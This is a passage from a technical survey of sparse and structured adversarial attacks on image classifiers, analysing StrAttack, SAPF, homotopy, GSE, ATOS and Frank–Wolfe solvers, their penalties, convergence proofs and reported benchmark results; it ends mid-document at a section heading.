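Xu and colleagues cite a convergence proof from *Linearized ADMM for Non-convex Non-smooth Optimization with Convergence Analysis* (Liu, Shen and Gu, 2017), but StrAttack does not meet the proof's conditions. The proof requires that some z satisfy all the equations linking it to the other copies, whatever values those copies take. StrAttack has three other copies, and one z cannot equal three different vectors. The proof also requires a loss whose gradient changes gradually, but the maximum in the Carlini–Wagner loss creates corners where the gradient jumps. Finally, it requires ρ to grow with the square of η, but StrAttack keeps ρ fixed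 while η increases.

These conditions are sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary, and StrAttack works well in practice on ordinary classifiers. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only a point where no small change improves the objective, and this may not be the smallest perturbation. An investigator therefore has to check each run, at least to confirm that the copies agree and that the label changes.

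### Overlapping groups

With disjoint groups, a single copy y is enough, because each entry takes part in one shrinkage step. Where groups overlap, an entry would need to shrink by different amounts at once. This is why StrAttack gives each group its own full copy of the perturbation. Copy i undergoes shrinkage inside group i and keeps its values elsewhere, and the update for z averages over all the copies:

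z = (ηzₖ + ρ(a′ + b′ + q′₁ + … + q′ₘ) − ∇F(zₖ))/(η + (2 + m)ρ).

Memory use rises quickly. A 13 × 13 mask with a stride of 2 has 144 × 144 = 20,736 positions on a 299 × 299 picture. Storing a copy of all 268,203 values for each position would take about 22 gigabytes at four bytes per value, and the multipliers would take as much again. Xu and colleagues report results with overlapping groups only for the small pictures of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

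The copies also slow the search. Outside its own group, each copy contributes only the previous value zₖ to the average, which keeps z close to that value. With 225 overlapping groups on CIFAR-10 and the suggested starting values, the formula divides the gradient by 232, compared with 8 for disjoint groups.

Both problems can be avoided by storing only the entries of each copy's own group, since a copy needs no others. In the ImageNet example, this would take 10.5 million values, about 39 times the size of the picture instead of 20,736 times. It would also remove the needless pull towards zₖ.

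### Refining the perturbation on a fixed support

The group lasso is useful for choosing a support, but it also makes the changes inside the chosen groups smaller than the other terms alone would. StrAttack therefore runs a second search without it. The first search gives a perturbation δ*. The method fixes at zero every entry whose absolute value in δ* is at most some cut-off σ, and then minimises F(δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² over the remaining entries, within the same pixel limits. (The published condition lacks the absolute value bars, and would delete every negative change if taken literally.)

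Two copies are now enough. On the entries that remain, the updates are

δ = ρa/(ρ + 2γ), moved to the nearest allowed value, and
z = (ηzₖ + ρ(δ + u/ρ) − ∇F(zₖ))/(η + ρ).

Both copies are zero everywhere else. The search can start from δ*, so it begins near a working perturbation.

Xu and colleagues used this refinement in all their experiments. They set σ to remove the smallest 3% of the non-zero changes, so nearly all the sparsity came from the first search. The second search succeeded for 73% of the perturbations. Presumably they kept the unrefined version for the rest, since they report an overall success rate of 100%.

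The same procedure works with a support from any source, so it could test whether the Carlini–Wagner perturbations that stopped working when Xu and colleagues trimmed them would work again after a second search.

### StrAttack against ungrouped attacks

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 test images each and attacked every one towards all nine wrong labels. For ImageNet, they used 100 images with nine random targets each. The classifiers were two small convolutional networks, with accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, and a ready-trained Inception v3. These are averages for randomly chosen targets, where both attacks always succeeded:

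| | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, StrAttack | ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | ImageNet, StrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed | 2,956 | 487 | 263,140 | 52,328 |
| ℓ1 norm | 12.1 | 7.13 | 198 | 152 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.347 | 0.353 | 0.679 | 1.06 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.075 |

On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed about a sixth as many values as the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, with almost the same ℓ2 norm. This is good evidence that most of the changes in an ordinary perturbation are avoidable. It does not show that StrAttack changes as few values as possible, because the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack is not designed to limit that number.

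The ImageNet results qualify the paper's claim that group sparsity comes without extra distortion. StrAttack's ℓ2 norm was 56% larger than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, and its largest single change was two and a half times as large (about 19 of the 256 levels, compared with 8). Xu and colleagues acknowledge the larger ℓ2 norm and explain that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises it directly. They also write that StrAttack has the lowest ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, but their figures contradict this.

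As with the ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the number of values changed varied greatly with the target label. On ImageNet, StrAttack changed an average of 14,462 values for the easiest of the nine labels, which take up at least 29 of the 529 squares, and 80,722 for the hardest, which take up at least 160.

StrAttack also changed fewer pixels than the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack against an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, meaning one trained on perturbed inputs so that small perturbations fool it less. On average, StrAttack changed 279 of the 784 pixels, while the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 723. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, both attacks succeeded on 10% of inputs. At a limit of 0.4, StrAttack succeeded on 99% and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 96%.

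Xu and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made for Inception v3 affected six other ImageNet networks. They counted an attack as successful if the target label was among the other network's top five predictions. StrAttack succeeded in 25% to 28% of cases, depending on the network, and the Carlini–Wagner attack in 15% to 25%. Some of what StrAttack finds is therefore common to several networks, but most of its perturbations did not transfer, even by this lenient standard. The paper also reports that StrAttack's perturbations overlap more with saliency maps than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Newer solvers, such as ATOS from Heshmati and colleagues, have produced sparser and more coherent patterns.

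### Separating position from magnitude

In StrAttack, one set of numbers determines both where the perturbation falls and how strong it is. Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (2020), separate the two. Their method, SAPF, writes each entry of the perturbation as a magnitude times a switch that is either 0 or 1. If p holds the magnitudes and M the switches, which form a mask, then δ = p ⊙ M, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The problem becomes

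minimise over p and M: ‖p ⊙ M‖₂² + λ₁L(x + p ⊙ M, t), with exactly k entries of M equal to 1.

The loss here is cross-entropy. The user sets k, so the number of changed values is an input to the search. This makes it easy to compare attacks at equal sparsity, but the number therefore does not measure how much of the picture the classifier relies on.

Trying every mask is out of the question, and a switch has no useful gradient. SAPF therefore lets the entries of M take any value and adds two conditions that only a true mask can satisfy together. With N entries in total, the conditions are:

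- every entry of M lies between 0 and 1, and
- ‖M − ½‖₂² = N/4, where ½ stands for a vector of halves.

An entry between 0 and 1 is at most ½ away from ½, so it contributes at most ¼ to the squared distance. The total can reach N/4 only if every entry is 0 or 1. For two entries, the first condition describes a square, and the second describes a circle that meets the square only at its four corners.

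The algorithm alternates between updating the magnitudes p and the mask M. With M fixed, it updates p by gradient descent, much as in an ordinary attack. With p fixed, it updates M by ADMM, using one copy of M for each condition. The first copy is M plus its scaled multiplier, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For the second copy, the algorithm subtracts ½ from each entry, rescales the result to length √N/2 and adds ½ back. Ignoring the multipliers, this turns a mask of (0.9, 0.2) into (1.07, 0.08), and clipping then gives (1, 0.08), which is closer to a true mask. The network's loss also depends on M, so the algorithm updates M by gradient descent on the loss and on M's deviation from the two copies and from k.

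All switches start at 1 and all magnitudes at 0, which gives every value the same chance of selection. The search runs for up to ten rounds, each with 2,000 gradient steps for the magnitudes and 2,000 for the mask, and repeats for up to six values of λ₁. On ImageNet, Fan and colleagues measured an average of 1,139 seconds per image, compared with 1,443 for StrAttack and 319 for the ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

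During this search, the mask can hold fractions, so the network may receive a perturbation that is not yet sparse. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) uses the same factorisation but updates a continuous version of the mask and converts it to a binary one before each multiplication, so every perturbation it tries respects the limit on changed pixels.

To group the changes, SAPF adds a penalty equal to the sum of the groups' ℓ2 norms, computed on the mask instead of the perturbation. For a binary mask, a group's norm is the square root of the number of entries equal to 1. Sixteen changed values therefore add 4 to the penalty if they share one group and 16 if each is in a different group. StrAttack can reduce its penalty by making the changes weaker, but SAPF's penalty ignores magnitudes, so SAPF can reduce it only by moving the changes into shared groups.

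Fan and colleagues demonstrate the grouped version on example photographs divided into 350 superpixels. With k unchanged, the perturbations gather around the objects and grow larger. The paper's main measurements, however, are for the version without groups.

### What the SAPF comparisons measured

Fan and colleagues ran the ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack first, then tuned the other attacks with its average number of changed values as a guide. The counts are similar by design, so the useful comparison is the size of the changes. For average targets on ImageNet, SAPF changed 56,218 values with an ℓ2 norm of 0.719, and StrAttack changed 58,581 with a norm of 0.974. On CIFAR-10, SAPF changed 539 values with a norm of 0.435, and StrAttack changed 543 with a norm of 0.524.

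SAPF's advantage may come partly from its freedom to place each change anywhere, while StrAttack's penalty applies to whole squares. Tuning also matters. In Xu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment, StrAttack changed only 487 values with a norm of 0.353, both better than SAPF's result. The two teams trained separate networks, though of similar design and accuracy, so this doesn't settle which method is better. It suggests that differences of this size between published attacks are weak evidence about the algorithms.

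The difference was larger on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. StrAttack succeeded in only 52% of attempts, with an average ℓ2 norm of 8.14, while SAPF always succeeded, with an average norm of 2.03. StrAttack failed because its search did not find suitable perturbations, although they existed.

Fan and colleagues also varied k. As k rose, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms fell and the ℓ1 norm rose, so the same photograph and target have a series of supports, from a few strong changes to many weak ones. For some photographs, they marked the positions shared by the supports for four different targets. Four random masks of the average ImageNet size would share only about 0.2% of the colour values, so a large shared area is unlikely to be chance. Such an area is more likely to matter to the original label than the support for any single target, although the classifier could also just be easy to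 disturb there in any direction.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SAPF has no convergence guarantee, but write that it always converged in their experiments. *AutoAdversary* (2022) reports that SAPF's official code did not converge on ImageNet, so it uses the published numbers for that comparison. On CIFAR-10, the code reached a 100% success rate both with about 322 changed values and with about 134, but the average ℓ2 norm was higher with fewer changes (0.72 versus 0.52).

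## Solvers that let the region form during the search: homotopy, GSE and ATOS

StrAttack's group lasso is easier to minimise than a count of changed groups, but it weakens the changes the attack needs. Three later solvers, the homotopy attack, GSE and ATOS, use penalties closer to a count and determine more of the region's extent during the search. The homotopy attack adds superpixels in stages, GSE grows regions around the first pixels it changes, and ATOS selects among overlapping windows.

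### Penalties closer to a count

Penalising the number of changes favours one concentrated change over the same total split in two, while penalising the ℓ1 norm favours neither. Penalising the sum of the square roots of the changes also favours the single change, since the sum is 0.71 for one change of 0.5 and 1 for two changes of 0.25.

Proximal operators show the same difference. Each one takes a value v and returns the y that minimises ½(y − v)² plus λ times the penalty on y. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

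| Value before | ℓ1 norm | Sum of square roots | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.310 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.423 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.949 | 1.0 |

The ℓ1 operator subtracts 0.1 from every value, however large. Keeping a few changes strong therefore requires a lower λ, which also preserves more weak changes. The count removes everything below √(2λ) = 0.447 and leaves the rest unchanged. The square root lies in between, because it removes small values and shrinks large ones only slightly.

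Zhu and colleagues found slight evidence of this. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, their count-based solver changed each selected colour value by 0.041 on average, close to their limit of 0.05. StrAttack changed twenty times as many values, by about 0.0025 on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that replacing the count with the ℓ1 norm may not be the best choice for sparse attacks.

A sharper penalty makes the problem harder to solve. For v = 0.5, the function ½(y − 0.5)² + 0.1√|y| has two local minima, at 0 and at 0.423, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero and any tiny step away from zero raises the total. The ℓ1 version has only one minimum. For a single value, a formula can compare the two candidates, but in a photograph the best choice for each group depends on the choices for the others.

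A true count of the changed groups is worse still, because it creates a local minimum for every set of groups. Once the changes within a set minimise the loss, a slightly different perturbation cannot reduce the count, and changing another group raises it by a whole unit. With 423 superpixels, Zhu and colleagues' average on ImageNet, there are about 10¹²⁷ such sets. He and Zhou (2026) note in *RLGPA* that finding the fewest pixels that change a label is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

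### The homotopy attack

Zhu and colleagues minimise the loss plus λ times the number of changed groups, and limit the change in each colour value to ε. A homotopy method solves a sequence of problems with gradually decreasing λ, starting each from the previous solution. The early problems allow almost no changes, so the perturbation starts sparse and grows only as much as needed as λ falls.

To find the starting weight, the attack raises λ until a single step leaves the perturbation at zero, lowers it until the first step makes the perturbation nonzero, and multiplies the result by a constant. It then runs an accelerated proximal gradient method at that weight. If the classifier still gives the photograph its original label, or any label other than the target, the attack lowers λ and continues from the current perturbation.

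The proximal step keeps or removes each group as a whole. Let s be the group's values after a gradient step of size α, and let c be the same values after clipping to the allowed range. The step keeps c if

‖s‖₂² − ‖c − s‖₂² > 2αλ,

and sets the whole group to zero otherwise. The left side is what the group gains by changing, less what clipping takes away.

Clipping can reverse the ranking of two groups. In an example with ε = 0.05, one group has four values of 0.08 and another has a single value of 0.2. The single value has the larger norm (0.2 against 0.16), but clipping removes most of it, so its score is 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175. The four values score 0.0256 − 0.0036 = 0.022. If 2αλ is 0.02, the attack keeps the group with several moderately useful values and drops the one with a single very sensitive value. A tight limit on intensity therefore affects both where the perturbation falls and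 how strong it is.

A small reduction in λ can make the number of changed values jump, so the attack lets each stage add only a fixed number of new ones and sets the weakest of the rest to zero. If the average change is well below ε, the attack treats the search as stuck in a poor local minimum. It then runs gradient descent on the loss over the current support, with hardly any penalty on size, and allows fewer new values in the next stage.

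In targeted ImageNet attacks, the ungrouped attack changed an average of 16,343 colour values without these devices and 2,889 with them. The classifier and objective were the same in both runs, and both always succeeded. More than four fifths of the larger support was therefore due to the search, and treating it as a map of what the classifier depends on would have been badly misleading.

### GSE's square-root penalty

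GSE, the attack from Sadiku and colleagues that needs no preset groups, first chooses pixels with a penalty that varies across the picture. It then minimises the size of the change on those pixels alone.

The penalty is the sum of the square roots of the absolute changes. This is the square root of the ½-quasinorm, which has the formula of an ℓp norm with p = ½. (It is only a quasinorm because it breaks the triangle inequality. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but their sum has size 4.) Its proximal operator has an exact formula. It returns 0 unless |v| is greater than the threshold

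T = (∛54 / 4)·(2λ)^(2/3),

and above the threshold it returns

(2/3)·v·(1 + cos(2π/3 − 2φ/3)), where φ = arccos((λ/4)·(|v|/3)^(−3/2)).

With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.945 × 0.342 = 0.323. For v = 0.5, φ is 1.195 radians and the outer cosine is 0.269, so the operator returns (2/3) × 0.5 × 1.269 = 0.423. Just above the threshold, it returns two thirds of v, so the output jumps from 0 to about 0.215, the smallest non-zero change the operator can produce. In the attack, λ in this formula is the penalty weight multiplied by the step size.

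This operator handles every colour value separately, so it produces scattered changes. Sadiku and colleagues add that the changes tend to be large and need not fall on the most important pixels. GSE's grouping comes entirely from how it adjusts λ.

### How GSE grows a region

Each colour value has its own λ, and all of them start equal. One iteration of the first phase goes as follows:

1. Take a gradient step on the loss plus a small ℓ2 penalty.
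2. Apply the proximal operator to each value with its own λ.
3. Move somewhat beyond the new point in the direction of the last move, a standard way of accelerating gradient methods that Nesterov introduced in 1983.
4. Make a mask that is 1 at every pixel with any change and 0 elsewhere.
5. Blur the mask by replacing each entry with a weighted average of the entries around it.
6. Where the blurred mask is above zero, divide λ by 1 plus its value. Everywhere else, divide λ by a constant q between 0 and 1, which raises it.

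A common 3 × 3 blur gives a weight of ¼ to the central pixel, ⅛ to each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/16 to each diagonal neighbour. If a single pixel has changed, λ starts at 0.1 and q is 0.9, one adjustment has this effect:

| Pixel | Blurred mask | New λ | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed pixel | 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.278 |
| Neighbour across an edge | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.299 |
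| Diagonal neighbour | 0.0625 | 0.094 | 0.310 |
| Any other pixel | 0 | 0.111 | 0.347 |

The differences are slight at first but compound with each iteration. If nothing else changes for ten iterations, the threshold falls to 0.147 for pixels that share an edge with the changed pixel and rises to 0.652 for distant pixels. A value of 0.3 would then be kept beside the changed pixel but set to zero anywhere else. Once a neighbour changes, it lowers λ for its own neighbours, and the region spreads.

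Before the first step, every pixel has the same threshold, so regions start from the values with the steepest gradient in the original photograph. Sadiku and colleagues look for the highest λ at which the first step changes anything, then search for a λ at which the attack succeeds.

The value of q determines how long a distant pixel can still join the perturbed region. The CIFAR-10 experiments use q = 0.25, which multiplies a distant pixel's λ by four at each iteration. After five iterations out of reach, a pixel has 1,024 times its original λ and about 100 times its original threshold, so the first few iterations practically settle which areas can change. The ImageNet experiments use q = 0.9, and all 50 iterations of the first phase raise a distant pixel's threshold only about 34-fold, so a region can more easily appear late.

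The first phase ends after 30 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. GSE then selects every colour value whose λ is lower than at the start, and minimises

L(x + δ, t) + μ‖δ‖₂

over those values alone, with μ as the weight on size. It uses accelerated gradient descent and sets everything outside the selection to zero after each step. This is the same idea as StrAttack's refinement on a fixed support, except that StrAttack refines only values that had already changed.

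GSE's selection is wider because it also includes pixels that never changed but were close to ones that did. The ℓ2 penalty does not tend to return them to zero, so most of them will change in the second phase. With the 3 × 3 blur, a single pixel that changed throughout the first phase would produce a 3 × 3 block in the final perturbation. The width of the blur therefore sets a minimum size for a region, and the outermost pixels of a GSE region are weak evidence about the classifier.

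The number of separate regions also depends on the settings. Sadiku and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, varying the length of the first phase. The perturbations averaged 16.3 separate clusters when that phase ran for 10 iterations and 4.4 when it ran for 100. The average ℓ2 norm stayed between 1.39 and 1.44, and every attack succeeded. Sixteen small regions and four larger ones therefore worked equally well for fooling this classifier, and the result gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. The published settings tend to produce few regions because Sadiku and colleagues chose them to minimise the number of changed pixels plus the number of clusters.

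### The smoothed count in ATOS

ATOS avoids growing outwards from a few starting pixels. It begins with a smooth penalty that allows changes everywhere and sharpens it until only a few windows still contain any. Heshmati and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy loss plus weighted penalties on the number of changed windows and, in some versions, on the largest change. In the smoothed count introduced earlier, each window G adds 1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / 2σ²). With σ = 0.1, a window whose squared size is 0.04 adds 1 − e⁻² = 0.865, which is most of a full unit. A window whose squared size is 0.0004 adds 1 − e^(−0.02) = 0.020, or almost nothing. In terms of the ℓ2 norm, these are windows of size 0.2 and 0.02, and what they add depends on σ:

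| σ | Window of norm 0.2 | Window of norm 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.865 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.865 |

When σ is large, the penalty is close to the squared ℓ2 norm divided by 2σ². It is then far larger for strongly perturbed windows than for weakly perturbed ones, so the perturbation spreads out. As σ shrinks, the penalty becomes nearly the same for every changed window, and keeping a weakly perturbed one is no longer worthwhile.

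The derivative of the penalty explains how a region forms. For one colour value δⱼ, it is

(δⱼ/σ²) × the sum of exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / 2σ²) over all windows G that contain δⱼ.

Each gradient step therefore pulls δⱼ towards zero, and the pull grows with the number of nearly empty windows that contain it. With the windows that ATOS uses on ImageNet, a weak, isolated change lies in 64 otherwise empty windows, so the sum is close to 64. Now suppose the weak change is in the 2 × 2 cell of pixels next to a strong change of norm 0.2, with σ = 0.1. The strong change lies in 56 of the 64 windows, and each of those 56 contributes only e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The sum is then 8 + 56 × 0.135 ≈ 15.6, about a quarter as much. Weak changes beside strong ones therefore last longer than isolated ones, and the perturbation contracts into patches.

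### Choosing σ and the step size

The search starts with σ large enough to make the penalty convex, so that the penalty has no misleading local minima. Heshmati and colleagues prove that this holds for overlapping groups along a line if

σ ≥ x_m·√(2n − 1),

where x_m is the largest absolute change and n the number of values in a group. For disjoint groups, the condition relaxes to σ ≥ x_m·√n, and for single values to σ ≥ x_m.

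A simpler argument gives a better bound. Each group's term is convex as long as the norm of the change in that group is at most σ. A sum of convex functions is convex, so √n is enough whether or not the groups overlap. For a 16 × 16 window with three colours, n is 768 and √n is 27.7. For images, Heshmati and colleagues recommend using the smaller n = 3 × 16 = 48 in their own formula, because a larger σ slows the search. With x_m = 1, this gives a starting σ of 9.7, which is too small to guarantee convexity for every possible perturbation. This hardly matters in practice, since the search starts from zero and the penalty is convex wherever every window's norm is below 9.7.

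More importantly, the penalty is convex but the network's loss is not, so the complete problem is non-convex. Heshmati and colleagues write that the penalty's convexity ensures convergence to a global minimum, but the global minimum of the penalty alone is a zero perturbation.

As σ falls, the penalty's slope changes more abruptly and gradient steps have to be shorter. For overlapping groups along a line with stride S, the theorem limits the step size α to

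α ≤ σ² / [(1 + 2(2n − 3)/e)·⌈n/S⌉],

where ⌈n/S⌉ is n/S rounded up. With n = 4, S = 2 and σ = 0.1, this is about 0.001. Halving σ divides the limit by four. ATOS avoids ever shorter steps by multiplying the penalty by σ², which cancels the σ² in the limit and lets one step size serve throughout. The limit takes no account of the network's loss, whose slope may change faster still, and Heshmati and colleagues chose the actual step size by trying a range of settings.

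### Limiting the largest change

Some versions of ATOS also discourage large changes by penalising the ℓ∞ norm. The exact gradient of this norm acts on only one value at a time, so each step reduces the largest change and leaves other large changes as they are. Heshmati and colleagues use a smooth approximation that spreads the gradient across all the values close to the maximum. If the largest absolute change is l, value k receives a share proportional to exp(p(|δₖ| − l)), where a larger p concentrates the gradient on values closer to the maximum.

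They use p = 10,000, which gives changes of 0.0500, 0.0499 and 0.0400 shares of 73%, 27% and practically zero. A difference of one brightness level, about 0.004, is enough to exempt a value, so the approximation is very close to the exact gradient.

The printed formula for the stand-in omits the term l, although the formula for its gradient is correct. Automatic differentiation of the printed stand-in would give the wrong gradient unless the code treated l as a constant.

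Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, handle the same norm without approximating it. They use the identity

λ‖δ‖∞ = the maximum of δᵀz over all vectors z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ.

For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) and λ = 1, the best z is (0, 0, −1, 0), which gives 0.4. The attack alternates between improving δ for the current z and moving z towards the largest changes. Both updates end in a projection that is easy to compute. This attack has no group penalty and changes the whole image, but the same step could replace the stand-in in a structured attack.

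### Rounding and restarting

ATOS runs 200 gradient steps at each σ, then halves σ and continues from the current perturbation. On ImageNet, the group-wise attack without an intensity limit has ten of these stages, which lower σ from 9.7 to about 0.019, or five brightness levels.

A smooth penalty brings weak changes close to zero but seldom exactly to zero. The attack therefore rounds the final picture to the 256 levels of an image file, which removes any change of less than half a level. Heshmati and colleagues call this step crucial for sparsity. Without it, almost every pixel could count as changed.

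ATOS then runs the classifier on the rounded picture. If the label is not the target, it doubles the weight on the loss and starts again from zero. The check on the rounded picture guarantees that any result ATOS accepts still gets the target label as a real image file. Because the weight doubles each time, the successful run may use up to twice the weight it needed, and a heavier weight can allow more windows to change. An investigator who wants the smallest region for a particular photograph could try intermediate weights once ATOS has succeeded.

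### Solvers published in 2026

The February 2026 paper *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* still cites ATOS as a recent example of structured sparsity. Most sparse solvers that appeared later in 2026 either select single pixels or work without gradients.

The closest related method, from *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026), works on sensor recordings rather than images. It looks for the sensors whose readings would have to differ for a classifier to label a patient's movement differently. It blends the recording with a similar one from the target class and gives each group of readings a gate, a number that the search can lower to switch the group off. Once the target class is probable enough, the search puts more weight on sparsity. According to the paper, the result is usually valid but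 not as sparse as possible, so a final step prunes it. The same pruning would add little computation to an image attack, which could restore one region at a time and keep the restoration if the label stays wrong.

He and Zhou's RLGPA works in this direction from the start. It uses only the classifier's label, so it begins with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and restores pixels to their original values in groups. The size of a group is proportional to the number of pixels that are still changed, and the attack redraws the groups after each success. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses how coarse the next step is. The pixels that remain changed at the end depend on the starting picture and the order of the restorations.

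*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes every attack that limits the number of changed pixels as a local search over which pixels to change and what values to give them. The current standard for measuring robustness to such attacks runs a random search and two versions of Sparse-PGD, and counts a picture as broken if any of the three succeeds. Sparse-PGD can compute its gradient with or without regard to the current mask, as *SegPAR* (2026) explains. The new attack, GRS, replaces all three with a random search that uses the gradient to suggest which pixel to change and accepts the change only if the loss improves. GRS chooses single pixels, but its acceptance rule addresses a weakness that GSE also has, which is that a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change and may be a poor guide to a large one.

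Other recent attacks choose the perturbation's shape in advance. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) adds tilted rectangles one at a time and adjusts them, using only the classifier's scores, until they cover about 1% or 2% of the picture. As with a fixed grid, the straight edges carry no information about the classifier. *XSPA* (2026) goes further and fixes an X-shaped support before the optimisation begins. Such a perturbation shows that changing pixels within the X is enough to fool the classifier, but the experimenter chose its location.

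### What the convergence proofs cover

The theorems behind these solvers, like those behind StrAttack, guarantee at most a stationary point, where no small adjustment helps to first order. Zhu and colleagues rely on such a theorem for the proximal gradient method they run at each value of λ. It assumes that the slope of the loss changes gradually, but their CIFAR-10 network contains max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several inputs and create corners in the loss. The theorem also doesn't cover the limit on new values or the steps that free a stuck search.

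For GSE, Sadiku and colleagues prove that the second phase behaves exactly like accelerated gradient descent on a problem with fewer variables. That phase may still miss the best perturbation, even on the chosen pixels, because the network's loss is not convex. They present the first phase, which chooses the region, as only a heuristic.

The theorem of Heshmati and colleagues applies to the whole ATOS objective, but only for a fixed σ and under several technical conditions, including that the iterates do not diverge to infinity. It does not cover shrinking σ, clipping the pixels or rounding the result.

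Even a complete proof of this kind would not show whether the solver could have found a smaller region, and the region may not be unique. If equal changes to a bird's left wing and right wing would each fool the classifier, each counts as one region, and a small difference in the starting gradient can determine which one the solver returns.

Proving that a region is the smallest requires a different kind of computation, which rules out every smaller attack. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) covers attacks that change at most k groups. Checking each choice of groups separately takes a lot of computation, so the method replaces the count with a limit on the sum of the groups' norms. The limit is the largest sum that k groups can reach, so the relaxed problem includes every attack on k groups, along with many that spread weaker changes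 over more groups. If no perturbation in this larger set changes the label, no attack on k groups can.

Combined with a successful attack, such a proof could establish the fewest squares that must change to fool the classifier on a particular photograph. If a solver succeeds by changing five squares, and verification rules out every attack on four squares of the same grid with the same limits on pixel values, then five is the minimum. But the relaxation may fail to rule out attacks that don't exist, which would leave the minimum unproven. Even if five is proven to be the minimum, changing a different set of five squares might also fool the classifier.

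## Frank–Wolfe solvers for low-rank and masked perturbations

Most of the solvers described so far add a weighted penalty to the loss, and the investigator has to find a weight that lets the attack succeed. A Frank–Wolfe solver instead lowers the loss as far as it can within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. FWnucl, the attack from Kazemi and colleagues, limits the perturbation's nuclear norm, while SAIF limits the size of each change and the sum of a mask's entries.

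### The Frank–Wolfe step

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the method in 1956. It needs a convex set C of allowed perturbations, which means that any weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed. If g is the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δₖ, the method first finds the allowed point that most lowers the linear approximation of the loss,

s = the v in C with the smallest gᵀv,

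and then moves part of the way towards it:

δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)δₖ + γₖs.

A common step size is γₖ = 2/(k + 2), which gives 1, ⅔, ½ and so on. The new point is a weighted average of two allowed points, so it never needs correcting.

A linear function reaches its minimum over the allowed set C at a corner, and for many norms the corners are simple. If C limits the ℓ1 norm to 1, each corner changes a single value by 1 or −1. Suppose the gradient at zero is (2, −5, 1, 0). The first step then goes all the way to the best corner, (0, 1, 0, 0). If the gradient there is (3, −1, 1, 0), the next corner is (−1, 0, 0, 0), and moving two thirds of the way toward it gives the perturbation (−0.67, 0.33, 0, 0). Because each step moves toward a corner with only one nonzero value, at most k values have changed after k steps.

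*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) tested an ℓ1-constrained Frank–Wolfe attack on a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack changed an average of 1, 2.37 and 2.78 colour values after 1, 5 and 10 steps. With the perturbation's ℓ1 norm limited to 64 brightness levels in total, ten steps lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 92.1%.

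The size of an early support therefore depends on the number of steps as well as on the classifier. A poor early choice also stays in the solution, because later steps shrink its weight without removing it. One variant adds "away steps", which take weight from the least useful piece and can delete it. In the same test, away steps made no difference, with 2.79 values changed after ten steps.

### The step for the nuclear norm

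FWnucl limits the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, to a radius ρ. For a single colour channel, any allowed matrix V is a sum of layers τᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, where aᵢ and bᵢ have length 1 and the strengths τᵢ add up to at most ρ. If G is the gradient arranged as a matrix, V changes the linearised loss by

τ₁·a₁ᵀGb₁ + τ₂·a₂ᵀGb₂ + …

For vectors of length 1, aᵀGb is never less than −σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of G. It equals −σ₁ when a = −u₁ and b = v₁, the pair of singular vectors that belongs to σ₁. The best choice is to spend the whole limit on that one layer:

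S = −ρ·u₁v₁ᵀ.

Each step thus adds a matrix of rank one, and after k steps the perturbation has rank k at most. (Kazemi and colleagues' definition of the step and their formula for it have opposite signs, but their algorithm passes in the negative gradient, so the update is correct.)

A Frank–Wolfe step needs only the first pair of singular vectors, whereas projecting onto the same set needs all of them. Kazemi and colleagues also ran a projected attack with the same limits. They tested both attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 81.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. After 20 steps with ρ = 3, accuracy fell to 3.1% with Frank–Wolfe and 74.5% with projection. Both methods search the same set, so a gap this large probably comes more from the tuning of the projected attack than from projection itself.

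FWnucl ignores the limits on pixel values during the search and clips the final image to the valid range. Clipping can increase the perturbation's rank and nuclear norm. For example, a 2 × 2 block of changes of 0.5 has rank 1 and nuclear norm 1, but if clipping sets one of the four changes to zero, the rank becomes 2 and the norm about 1.12. This may explain why the perturbations in one of the MNIST tests had an average nuclear norm of 1.26 under a limit of 1.

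### Low rank does not confine the change

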